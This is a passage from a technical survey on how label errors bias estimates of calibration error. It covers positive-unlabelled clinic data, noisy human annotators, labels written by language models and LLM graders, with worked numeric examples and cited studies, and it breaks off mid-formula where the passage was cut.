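which is $d$ times the bin's share of the positives. Futami and Ishida prove this for any group and any weighting of the scores. For a calibrated predictor, the correct moments are all zero, so only the shifts remain. They all have the same sign, and the bins' shares of the positives add up to 1. With unlimited data, the predictor therefore appears to have an ECE of exactly $|d|$.

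The table shows the diabetes frequency that the corrected estimate would imply at each score in the clinic, for three values of the prior.

| Score | Prior 0.10 | Prior 0.20 (correct) | Prior 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **Apparent ECE** | **0.10** | **0** | **0.05** |

In the first column, the prior is the share of patients with a diagnosis, which is one tenth. Using this prior amounts to counting unlabelled cases as negative, so it gives the same wrong frequencies and the same ECE of 0.10.

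The error in a single bin can be much larger than $|d|$. With a prior of 0.25, the frequency at a score of 0.80 is off by 0.20, so the predictor would have an apparent MCE of 0.20. The error also differs between subgroups. If the predictor is perfectly calibrated on a group, that group's apparent ECE is $|d|$ times the ratio of its positive rate to the overall rate. If diabetes is twice as common in one such group as in the whole clinic, the group's apparent ECE is $2|d|$, and a maxECE audit would tend to flag it.

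For a miscalibrated predictor, the estimated ECE can be too high or too low by at most $|d|$. For example, the halved scores look perfectly calibrated with a prior of 0.10 because the error in the prior cancels the error in the scores.

### Where the prior comes from

An auditor who wants ECE to within 0.01 therefore needs to know the prior to within about 0.01. The clinic could estimate it by testing a random sample of patients. If the true prior is 0.20, a sample of 1,600 gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.01. But the clinic could then use those 1,600 clean labels to compute an ordinary ECE, which would be about as precise. The correction is more useful when the prior comes from elsewhere, such as a published health survey that lacks the inputs the predictor needs.

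Using the predictor's mean score as the prior assumes that the scores are right on average, which is part of what the audit is supposed to test. The halved scores have a mean of 0.10, and with that as the prior they would appear perfectly calibrated.

The PU data put a ceiling on the prior $\pi$. The positives in a bin can't outnumber the cases in it, so $\pi$ can be at most the bin's share of all cases divided by its share of the positives. In the clinic, the top bin holds 10% of patients and 40% of the known positives, which gives a ceiling of 0.25. Some methods estimate the prior by looking for a range of scores that contains almost only positives, where the ceiling is close to the true prior. But a fifth of the patients in the clinic's top bin are healthy, so such a method would return 0.25 and the calibrated predictor would appear to have an ECE of 0.05.

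Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) point out in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Examples* that most research on PU learning assumes a known prior, randomly drawn positives, or both. They study how many examples a learner needs when the prior is unknown. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre propose an estimator for when the target population has a different prior from the population that supplied the PU data. This could arise in a calibration audit that takes known positives from one hospital and unlabelled patients from another. The corrected moment remains valid if it uses the second hospital's prior and positive patients have the same distribution of scores at both hospitals.

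### When the known positives are not a random draw

Doctors look for diabetes in patients with obvious symptoms or known risk factors, rather than testing at random. Those symptoms and risk factors often also raise a predictor's score, so the known positives will usually include too many high scores.

Suppose the clinic's doctors have found 480 of the 800 diabetics with a score of 0.80, 420 of the 900 with a score of 0.30 and 100 of the 300 with a score of 0.05. The number of diagnosed patients is still 1,000, and the auditor knows the correct prior. But the top bin now holds 48% of the known positives instead of 40%, which raises its implied frequency from 0.80 to 0.96. At the lowest score, the implied frequency falls from 0.05 to 0.033. The calibrated predictor therefore appears to have an ECE of 0.032, and recalibration would make its scores too extreme. The auditor cannot detect the problem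 from the data, because all the implied frequencies lie between 0 and 1.

In general, if $Q_b$ is the share of the known positives in bin $b$ and $P_b$ the share of all positives, a calibrated predictor appears to have an ECE of

$$\pi\sum_b |Q_b - P_b|.$$

The bias is smaller when positives are rare. It also depends on the predictor, because selection matters only to the extent that it is related to the scores.

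The estimated ECE for a subgroup can be wrong even when the overall estimate is right. Suppose the clinic's patients belong to two equally large groups with the same distribution of scores, and the predictor is calibrated in both. Doctors have diagnosed 60% of the diabetics in one group and 40% in the other, regardless of score. The known positives then have the right distribution of scores overall, and the estimated ECE for the whole clinic is zero. But the second group supplies only 40% of the known positives instead of half, so its diabetes rate appears to be 16% instead of 20%. Its estimated ECE is 0.04, and the predictor seems to overstate that group's risk. Recalibrating by group would therefore lower the scores of the patients whose diabetes doctors miss more often.

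The assumption also fails if some diagnoses are mistaken. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* covers this case by allowing some of the labelled "positives" to be negative. If 5% of the clinic's diagnoses were wrong, and the mistaken ones were drawn at random from the healthy patients, the calibrated predictor would appear to have an ECE of 0.011. This error is easy to correct if the share of mistakes is known. The labelled group is then a mixture of positives and negatives in known proportions, and Futami and Ishida derive a corrected moment for such mixtures.

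Selective diagnosis is harder to correct. The usual approach relies on the *propensity score*. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the probability that a given positive case has a label. If the clinic knew these probabilities, it could weight each diagnosed patient by one divided by their propensity. The 480 diagnosed patients with a score of 0.80 each had a 60% chance of a diagnosis, so they would count as 480/0.6 = 800, the correct number. The clinic wouldn't need the prior. But it can't learn the propensities from its records alone, because a low diagnosis rate in a group of patients could mean that few of them are ill or that doctors have found few of those who are.

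## Labels from human annotators who make mistakes

Hiring people to label every case fills the gaps that medical records leave, but people make mistakes. Hanada and Futami estimate a predictor's ECE from the answers of several unreliable annotators, without clean labels. Their method assumes each annotator's error rates are the same at every score, which may not hold if annotators make more mistakes on hard cases.

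### Frequencies pulled towards the middle

Let $a$ be an annotator's false-positive rate, the share of true negatives that the annotator calls positive. Let $b$ be the true-positive rate, the share of true positives that the annotator calls positive. Among the cases with a given score, a share $m$ is truly positive. The annotator then calls a share

$$b\,m + a\,(1-m) = a + (b-a)\,m$$

of them positive. The clinic that had diagnosed half of its diabetics fits this formula with $a=0$ and $b=0.5$, which is why counting undiagnosed patients as healthy halved every frequency.

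Suppose an annotator mislabels 10% of positive cases and 10% of negative cases ($a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$). If 90% of the cases with some score are positive, the annotator calls 82% of them positive. A correct forecast of 0.9 therefore looks overconfident by eight percentage points, while a forecast of 0.82 for the same cases looks perfect. At a true frequency of 0.1, the observed frequency is 0.18. The two kinds of mistake cancel only at a true frequency of 0.5. For a calibrated predictor with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the apparent ECE is 0.05 even with unlimited data.

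Labelling more cases only measures the 0.82 more precisely. Averaging the answers of several annotators with these error rates doesn't help either, because each of them calls 82% of the cases positive.

A majority vote does better if the annotators make their mistakes independently. At least two of three annotators are wrong 2.8% of the time, so the vote gives a frequency of 0.878. With five annotators, the frequency is 0.893. But if all the annotators make the same mistakes, it stays at 0.82. Voting can also increase errors. If three independent annotators each miss 60% of the positives, their majority vote misses 65% of them.

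Hanada and Futami prove more generally that any fixed rule for combining the answers turns $m$ into $c_0+(c_1-c_0)m$, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the rule's average outputs for true negatives and true positives. The result is correct at every frequency only if $c_0=0$ and $c_1=1$.

### The corrected label

If $a$ and $b$ are known, we can undo the distortion by replacing each answer $A$, which is 0 or 1, with

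$$U = \frac{A-a}{b-a}.$$

In the example, a "yes" becomes 1.125 and a "no" becomes −0.125. These values are not meaningful labels for individual cases, but their averages are correct. In the bin with 82% "yes" answers, the average is 0.82 × 1.125 − 0.18 × 0.125 = 0.9. ECE depends on the labels only through each bin's total, so replacing each label with $U$ gives an unbiased estimate of every residual moment.

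Epidemiologists correct mortality statistics in the same way. *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* gives a worked example with two causes of death, A and B. An algorithm correctly classifies 95% of deaths from A and 65% of deaths from B, and assigns 53% of all deaths to A. Solving for the true share of deaths from A gives 30%.

The correction makes the estimate noisier because it divides by $b-a$. For a calibrated predictor at a score of 0.9, a clean label has variance 0.09 and a corrected label 0.23, so it takes about 2.6 times as many cases to match the precision of clean labels. Averaging the corrected labels of three independent annotators reduces this to 1.5 times. A single annotator who is barely better than chance ($a=0.4$, $b=0.6$) raises it to about 68 times.

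The extra noise raises the estimated ECE, as usual. For the calibrated predictor with evenly spread scores and ten bins, the estimates average:

| Labels | 1,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| One annotator, uncorrected | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| One annotator, corrected | 0.044 | 0.004 |

When annotators differ in reliability, Hanada and Futami weight each one's corrected label by the inverse of its noise variance. They also bound the total error of the estimate. With $M$ equal-width bins, $n$ cases and estimated rates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, the error for a single annotator is, with probability at least $1-\eta$, no more than

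$$\frac{L}{M} + \frac{1}{\hat b-\hat a}\sqrt{\frac{2\,(M\ln 2+\ln\frac{2}{\eta})}{n}} + \frac{\max(|\hat a-a|,\,|\hat b-b|)}{\hat b-\hat a}.$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the gap between true frequency and score can change. The three terms account for cancellation inside bins, sampling noise and errors in the estimated rates. With ten bins and 10,000 cases, the sampling term at 95% probability is 0.046 for clean labels, 0.058 for $\hat b-\hat a=0.8$ and 0.23 for $\hat b-\hat a=0.2$. If one of the rates is off by 0.01, the last term adds 0.0125 when the difference is 0.8 and 0.05 when it is 0.2. Adding evaluation cases reduces neither this term nor the effect of a wrong class prior. The last term also depends on the true rates, so an auditor who doesn't know them can't use the bound as a confidence interval.

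### Recovering the error rates without clean labels

We cannot estimate an annotator's error rates from that annotator's answers alone, however many we collect. Let $a$ be the share of actual negatives that the annotator calls positive, and $b$ the share of actual positives. Suppose the scores $z$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the annotator calls a share $0.35+0.3z$ of the cases at each score positive. An annotator with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.8$ would produce this share if the true frequency of positives were $0.25+0.5z$, which gives an ECE of 0.125. An annotator with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$ would produce the same share if the true frequency were $0.3125+0.375z$, which gives an ECE of 0.156.

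A second annotator adds information about agreement, but that alone still doesn't determine how accurate each annotator is. If half the cases are positive, two annotators who are right 80% and 70% of the time give the same pattern of joint answers as two who are right 65% and 90% of the time.

The predictor's scores can resolve this. Suppose the auditor divides the cases into a low-score and a high-score group, and doesn't know that two annotators both have $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$.

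| Group | Truly positive (unknown) | Each annotator says positive | Both say positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| High scores | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

When two annotators have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, the share of cases that both call positive is $(a+b)\,q-ab$, where $q$ is the share that each calls positive. The two groups therefore give two points on a straight line. Its slope is (0.57 − 0.17)/(0.66 − 0.26) = 1, so $a+b=1$. Its intercept is 0.17 − 0.26 = −0.09, so $ab=0.09$. Therefore $a$ and $b$ are 0.1 and 0.9, in some order. To tell which is which, the auditor must also assume that annotators say "positive" more often for positives than for negatives.

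If the annotators have different error rates, there are six unknowns, namely two error rates for each annotator and the true share of positives in each group. The six observed shares still determine them, and Hanada and Futami give the formula. The setup goes back to Hui and Walter's 1980 work on evaluating diagnostic tests. The predictor doesn't have to be calibrated, but the two groups must contain different shares of positives. If those shares are close, small sampling errors can change the estimated error rates a lot.

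With three annotators, the auditor doesn't need the scores. If $\delta_j$ is annotator $j$'s value of $b-a$ and $\mu$ is the overall share of positives, the covariance between the answers of annotators $j$ and $k$ is $\mu(1-\mu)\,\delta_j\delta_k$. Multiplying the covariance of annotators 1 and 2 by that of 1 and 3, then dividing by that of 2 and 3, gives $\mu(1-\mu)\,\delta_1^2$. The three-way moment of the answers, which measures how lopsided they are, can then be used to find $\mu$. Hanada and Futami fit this model, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, with an algorithm that alternates between estimating the probability that each case is positive and using those probabilities to update the error rates.

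All of these methods require the annotators' mistakes to be independent of each other, given the true label and the score. The correction itself is valid without this independence, so an auditor who has the error rates from another source can use it even if the annotators copy each other.

### Simulated annotators

Hanada and Futami first tested the estimator on synthetic data with three simulated annotators, whose error rates ranged from 6% to 18%. Estimating the error rates and the ECE on the same 8,000 cases worked better than using half the cases for each. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, whose true ECE is 0, the estimate averaged 0.013 with all the cases and 0.020 with the split. For one of two miscalibrated predictors, a simple majority vote was about as accurate as the correction, but for the other, the correction was clearly better at larger sample sizes.

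They then tested recalibration on four of the tabular datasets that Hansen and colleagues had used. They trained six kinds of model on the original labels, but recalibrated them using only labels from two to four simulated annotators. On average over the settings, these annotators labeled about 15% of negatives as positive and about 16% of positives as negative. The table gives oracle estimates of ECE, averaged over all models and settings. "Fixed bins" means replacing each score with the average label in its bin.

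| Dataset | Before | Platt, raw | Platt, corrected | Fixed bins, raw | Fixed bins, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.066 | 0.123 | 0.024 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| CreditDefault | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| HMDA | 0.064 | 0.140 | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| MEPS | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

On ACSIncome, Platt scaling on the raw annotations nearly doubles the ECE, because it moves the scores towards the annotators' distorted frequencies. With corrected labels, the same method lowers ECE to about a third of its original value. Temperature scaling shows a similar contrast, except on MEPS, where even the corrected version raises ECE from 0.107 to 0.121 because its one parameter can't shift all the scores up or down.

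The improvement over the original predictors is somewhat inflated, because the six models again include the SVM whose ECE is roughly its error rate. If that rate is close to the 18% average for all models and datasets, the SVM contributes about 0.03 to the average ECE of 0.066 on ACSIncome. The difference between raw and corrected labels doesn't depend on this. But the simulated annotators make mistakes exactly as the method assumes, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works when real annotators make mistakes in other ways.

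The annotators' error rates were fairly easy to recover. The corrected estimate of ECE differed from the oracle estimate by an average of 0.006 with two annotators and 0.004 with four. Knowing the exact error rates would have roughly halved these differences.

### An earlier correction for many classes

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, describes a similar correction for classifiers with many classes, first published with two colleagues in 2024. It assumes that with probability $\varepsilon$ an annotator replaces the correct class with one of the other $k-1$ classes at random. A correct prediction then matches the label with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and a wrong one matches it by luck with probability $\varepsilon/(k-1)$. If $A$ is now the true accuracy in a confidence bin, the observed accuracy is

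$$\tilde A = (1-\varepsilon)\,A + \frac{\varepsilon}{k-1}\,(1-A).$$

This is the earlier formula with "the prediction was right" as the event, $b=1-\varepsilon$ and $a=\varepsilon/(k-1)$. With nine classes and $\varepsilon=0.2$, predictions that are right 95% of the time seem right 76% of the time. Temperature scaling on such labels therefore lowers confidence far too much.

Penso chooses the temperature that minimises the corrected calibration error. On a nine-class set of colon tissue images with 20% label noise, a 50-layer network had an ECE of 0.115 before recalibration. Temperature scaling on the noisy labels raised it to 0.129. The corrected version lowered it to 0.025, close to the 0.023 achieved with clean labels.

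The method also works when some mistakes are more common than others, if the auditor knows the probability of each. These probabilities form a matrix, and multiplying each bin's table of predictions and noisy labels by the inverse of that matrix recovers the table for clean labels.

Estimating the noise matrix is harder. Penso tested this on chest X-rays, more than 60% of which showed no disease. With 5% label noise, the correction gave an ECE of 0.043 using the true matrix and 0.129 using the estimated one. Ignoring the noise gave 0.057, so correcting with the estimated matrix was worse than not correcting at all. With 20% noise, correcting with the estimated matrix was better, giving 0.056 compared with 0.116 when the noise was ignored. Penso attributes the difficulty to class imbalance, for which there was no reliable way to estimate the matrix.

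### Real annotators: animals and vehicles

The CIFAR-10N dataset contains labelling mistakes made by real people. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten classes, such as cat, dog, truck and ship. Three people labelled each image. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, and taking a majority vote reduced this to 9%.

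Hanada and Futami merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles. They used CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image, as the predictor and its probability for "animal" as the score. They estimated the annotators' error rates from the annotators' answers alone and kept the original CIFAR-10 labels as the reference. The table gives the ECE on 20,000 test images, computed with the reference labels, the raw average of the three annotators' labels, and the corrected labels.

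| Recalibration | Reference ECE | Annotators' ECE | Corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0213 | 0.0283 | 0.0244 |
| Fixed bins, raw | 0.0435 | 0.0045 | 0.0470 |
| Temperature, raw | 0.0577 | 0.0233 | 0.0608 |
| Platt, raw | 0.0575 | 0.0214 | 0.0607 |
| Fixed bins, corrected | 0.0047 | 0.0429 | 0.0048 |
| Temperature, corrected | 0.0056 | 0.0471 | 0.0042 |
| Platt, corrected | 0.0064 | 0.0478 | 0.0036 |

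With raw annotations, all three recalibration methods lower the annotators' ECE but at least double the reference ECE, so someone without reference labels would wrongly conclude that recalibration had worked. With corrected labels, the annotators' ECE rises and the reference ECE falls. In every row, the corrected ECE is close to the reference ECE and moves in the same direction, although it uses no reference labels.

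The differences among the last three rows are too small to rank the methods. With 20,000 images and ten bins, even a calibrated predictor with evenly spread scores would have an average ECE of 0.007. The standard deviations in the paper come from five fits evaluated on the same test images, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of those images.

This is encouraging, because nobody designed the mistakes to suit the method. But the task may be unusually favorable. Wei and colleagues found that people mostly confused similar classes, such as trucks with automobiles or one animal with another, and merging the classes removes these mistakes. Only about 4% of the merged labels seem to have been wrong, since fitting to the raw annotations moved the predictor about that far from the reference labels. Many of the remaining mistakes may come from careless workers, whose error rate would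 be much the same for every image.

### More mistakes on hard cases

The formula $a+(b-a)m$ assumes that a positive case is equally easy to miss whether its score is 0.1 or 0.9. There is good reason to doubt this. Wei and colleagues tested whether the mistakes in CIFAR-10N depended only on the true class and found that they also depended on the image. Their error rates point the same way. If the three workers had made mistakes independently, all three would have been right on 56% of the images, but the actual figure was 60%, so mistakes tended to fall on the same images. (Some of this clustering would occur anyway because certain classes are harder than others.)

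Pathologists show the same pattern. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* reports good agreement on high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer, but only moderate agreement on the low-grade form. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists read the same biopsies again after six months and repeated their earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign lesions with abnormal cells.

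Label error rates can vary among images of the same class even when the overall error rate is low. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) measures this variation and finds some in every setting it tests, though the variation did not always increase with the amount of noise. Because the noise came from deliberate corruption, these results provide little evidence about how human annotators make mistakes.

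Variation in the annotators' error rate between cases does not harm the correction if it is unrelated to the score. It becomes a problem when annotators make more mistakes on the cases where the predictor is less certain. Suppose a calibrated predictor gives a third of the cases each of the scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Annotators mislabel 2% of the cases scored 0.1 or 0.9 and 26% of those scored 0.5. Overall, they still have $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$.

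| Score and true frequency | Annotators' error rate | Share called positive | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.116 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 0.884 | 0.98 |

The raw annotations give an ECE of 0.011, and the correction raises it to 0.053, although the true value is zero. Annotators make many mistakes on cases forecast at 0.5, but these cancel, so the raw frequencies are nearly right. The correction adjusts the clear cases for mistakes that annotators rarely make on them. Recalibrating on the corrected labels would turn calibrated forecasts of 0.9 into overconfident forecasts of 0.98.

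Estimating the error rates from the answers of three such annotators doesn't solve the problem. They tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so they agree more often and their estimated error rate is 8.4% instead of 10%. The corrected ECE is still 0.041. The model used to estimate the error rates also fits the answers perfectly, because it has seven parameters and three annotators give seven independent frequencies.

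More score groups make a check possible. With two annotators who have the same error rates, the points for all groups should lie on one line. In the example, both annotators say "positive" for 9.6% of the cases with a score of 0.1 and 86.4% of those with a score of 0.9. The line through these points gives 48% at a score of 0.5, but the actual share is 31%. A difference this large would be obvious in a few hundred cases. A fourth annotator would also provide a check. Neither check can distinguish mistakes that vary with the score from annotators influencing each other, but failing either one is a reason not to trust the correction.

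### When disagreement is not a mistake

The correction also assumes that each case has one true answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement between annotators often reflects real ambiguity, for example about whether one sentence implies another. It argues that a model's confidence should therefore match the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would give the predicted label.

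By that standard, majority votes are the problem because they hide disagreement. In a simulation by Tao and colleagues, annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases, and the vote gave them all the majority label. Temperature scaling on the votes lowered the ECE measured against votes from 0.033 to 0.011, but raised the ECE measured against individual annotators from 0.063 to 0.096, because it made the predictor more confident about cases on which annotators disagreed. In its simplest form, their remedy fits the temperature to one randomly chosen annotation per case, which worked as well in their benchmarks as using all the annotations.

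This is close to the raw recalibration that did badly on CIFAR-10N when measured against the reference labels. Someone who shares their view would instead judge that experiment by the annotators' column, where the corrected methods raise ECE from 0.028 to more than 0.04. The reference column is clearly the right one for a tumor that a later test can confirm, but a judgment such as whether a comment is offensive may have no reference label to recover.

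Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, point out that CIFAR-10's original labels come from web searches for full-size pictures, which the dataset's creators then shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. People who label the small versions have a harder task, so some of their apparent mistakes are reasonable readings of a blurry image. Ushio and colleagues want to estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. They assume only that cases with a higher share of positive votes are more likely to be positive, not that error rates are fixed. A non-decreasing curve can then map vote shares to probabilities even if people make more mistakes on hard cases, but fitting that curve requires some reference labels.

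## Labels written by language models

Language models now write many of the labels that human annotators used to supply. Errors in these labels make a predictor worse if a developer trains or recalibrates it on them, but its ECE is still meaningful if it is computed from clean labels. If an evaluator instead computes ECE from the model-written labels, the errors don't change the predictor but may make its ECE wrong.

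### Training on wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied how labels written by a language model affect training. Their predictor, Laya, reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. A language model wrote 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages, along with the intended answers. In a second pass, the model answered the questions without seeing the intended answers, and Khan and Misri kept only the messages on which both passes agreed.

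They then replaced some training labels with either a random wrong option (*symmetric* noise) or the wrong option that models trained on clean labels rank highest (*confusable-pair* noise). They left the test labels unchanged. ECE here is the top-class version with 15 equal-width bins.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (mean of four seeds) | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
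| 10% symmetric noise | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% symmetric noise | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% symmetric noise | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20% confusable-pair noise | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

The models trained on clean labels were overconfident by 6.6 points, while the model trained with 10% wrong labels was underconfident by 4.6. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so judging by ECE alone, the wrong labels did no harm and may even have helped slightly.

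This change doesn't show in ECE because ECE sums the absolute values of the bins' residual moments. The signed gap, confidence minus accuracy, sums the same moments with their signs reversed, so that overconfidence is positive. If $O$ is the total from overconfident bins and $U$ the total from underconfident ones, then ECE is $O+U$ and the signed gap is $O-U$, so the two numbers together show how much of the error lies in each direction. For the clean models, $O$ is 6.8 points and $U$ is 0.2. With 10% noise, $O$ falls to 0.9 and $U$ rises to 5.5.

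The signed gap must pass through zero between these two noise levels, at about 6% noise if it changes linearly. ECE would probably be lower there than with clean labels, so a developer who chose training data by ECE might prefer the corrupted set. The sign also matters in use, because an overconfident ticket router acts on cases it should send to a person, while an underconfident router sends too many to one.

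The test set is large enough to show the change of sign, because the signed gap has a sampling error of only about one point. Each noisy result comes from a single seed, but all four noisy runs were underconfident.

ECE can also be misleading when comparing types of noise. At a 20% noise rate, confusable-pair noise gives a lower ECE than symmetric noise, although it reduces accuracy by 7.4 points instead of 3.4. Mean confidence is almost the same in both runs, and the confusable-pair model has the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy because it makes more mistakes.

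### Corrupted targets or a corrupted calibration slice

Wrong labels could have lowered confidence in two ways. Training on them leads the model to give some probability to wrong options. They also affect recalibration, because Laya's trainer holds back about a tenth of the training rows and fits temperatures on them. In the noisy runs, these held-back rows had the same share of wrong labels as the rest. Khan and Misri point out that none of their runs separates the two effects.

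A temperature can't change which option ranks first, so the lost accuracy must come from the corrupted training targets. The lost confidence could come from either the temperature or the targets. If the test labels had contained the same symmetric noise, the three models' accuracies would have been roughly 79%, 68% and 50%, slightly below their mean confidences of 82%, 71% and 54%. Their confidence therefore roughly matches their accuracy on corrupted labels, which either cause would produce.

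Fitting the temperatures of a noisy model on a clean slice would separate the effects. If the slice turned out to be the main cause, the repair would take little work, because only 281 rows would need checking. A developer who couldn't check them could use the noise correction that Penso describes, which needs the average noise in each bin rather than a decision about each label.

The "clean" test labels are also machine-made. A model from another family gave different answers for 37 of the 1,065. Counting either answer as correct in those cases raises the clean models' accuracy to 88.0% and lowers their overconfidence from 6.6 to 5.5 points, so disputed test labels don't explain the change of sign.

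The effect of label noise on ECE also depends on the training loss. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) compares three losses, with results averaged over three seeds. When the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 20%, ECE increased from 0.28 to 0.37 with generalised cross-entropy but fell from 0.29 to 0.24 with symmetric cross-entropy. One failed run had an ECE of 0.0001 because the model had learned almost nothing and gave every sign nearly the same probability.

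### When a language model grades the answers

Some calibration evaluations use machine-made labels. Researchers ask a language model questions, have it state its confidence in each answer, and use an automatic grader to mark each answer right or wrong. The grader may be another language model or a rule that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer.

Few researchers check automatic graders against people. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveys 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used an automatic grader to judge correctness, and only 14 of the 61 compared the grader with people.

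In *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025), six language models answered 4,326 short factual questions and stated their confidence, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. ECE ranged from 0.45 to 0.81. To check the grader, the study measured agreement on a sample of 100 answers and reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is only weak evidence that the ECE estimates are accurate, because their accuracy also depends on the confidence levels at which the grader makes mistakes.

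Chhikara also had each model grade its own answers. The measured accuracy of the three smallest models rose from about 5% to between 8% and 10%, partly because they were poor graders. Yet no model's ECE changed by more than 0.028, because these models were so overconfident that a few grading mistakes hardly mattered. The same mistakes would matter much more for a well-calibrated model, such as GPT-4o when it could choose from four listed answers. Its ECE was only 0.037 in that format, although grading is also easier there.

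Even a perfect grader gives wrong labels if the reference answers are wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for language models. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the items with a revised question or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 percentage points. On the full set, its accuracy rose by 10 points and its calibration error fell from 45 to 36. (The measure is a smoothed root-mean-square gap, not ECE.)

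Wrong reference answers had therefore made the models look more overconfident than they were. The size of the effect is less certain, because some of the questions changed as well as the answers. The reviewers also used disagreement between language models and the reference answers to help find flawed items, so they were less likely to notice wrong reference answers that the models shared.

### Grader errors that depend on the answer

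Most comparisons between automatic and human grading use AUROC instead of ECE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, not on their size.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested seven graders on eight confidence measures, four models and four datasets. They also collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers. Some word-overlap graders favored short answers. Some confidence measures did too, because the probability of a whole answer shrinks with every added word. This shared bias made those measures look better than they were. With some of these graders, answer length alone was a competitive confidence measure, but it ranked last when language models did the grading. The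 language-model graders agreed best with the human ratings and depended least on length.

Santilli and colleagues prove that grading errors unrelated to confidence pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't change the expected ranking of confidence measures, as long as the grader is better than chance. The same errors can change the ranking by ECE. As with human annotators, random mistakes on 10% of answers turn true frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.82 and 0.18. A calibrated measure that gives 0.9 and 0.1 then has an apparent ECE of 0.08. A second measure with the same AUROC gives those answers 0.85 and 0.15. Its true ECE is 0.05 but its apparent ECE is 0.03, so it wrongly appears better calibrated than the first.

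Ilia and Aziz compared seven confidence measures under human and automatic grading, with 100 answers in each of 12 settings. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, stated confidence did best under human grading, with an AUROC of 0.92. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 with the automatic graders that agreed well with people and 0.70 with those that agreed moderately. On a second set of questions, its AUROC fell from 0.78 under human grading to 0.47, which is worse than guessing, with the graders that agreed poorly. The best measures usually lost the most. Graders with similar overall accuracy could produce quite different rankings because their mistakes fell on answers with different levels of confidence.

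The wording of an answer can lead a language model to mislabel it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers without changing their content. Hedging lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy as a grader from 95.0% to 47.8% on GPT-4 answers that people had judged correct. The model also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged. Human graders showed no such bias, and the accuracy of the much larger Llama-3-70B fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. These models are old, and newer graders may do better.

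The study's error rates can be used to illustrate how this could affect ECE. Suppose a calibrated model states 90% confidence for half its answers, which it words confidently, and 50% for the other half, which it hedges. Llama-3-8B would mark about 85% of the first half and 30% of the second as correct, for an apparent ECE of 0.12. Llama-3-70B would mark 88% and 58% as correct, for an apparent ECE of 0.05, so the hedged answers would look underconfident. A simple precaution is to remove the stated confidence and any hedging before grading.

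### What a small set of human labels can correct

If people also label some of the graded answers, one way to use their labels is to estimate the grader's error rates and then apply the same correction as for human annotators, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does. This correction fails if the error rates vary with confidence. For example, Llama-3-8B's error rates on unhedged answers would turn the 30% above into an impossible −55%.

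The other way is *prediction-powered inference*, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes for accuracy. It measures how far the grader overcounts correct answers on the human-labelled sample and subtracts that amount from the grader's total. The same subtraction works for a bin's residual moment. With $n$ graded answers, of which people also label a random $m$, the corrected moment is

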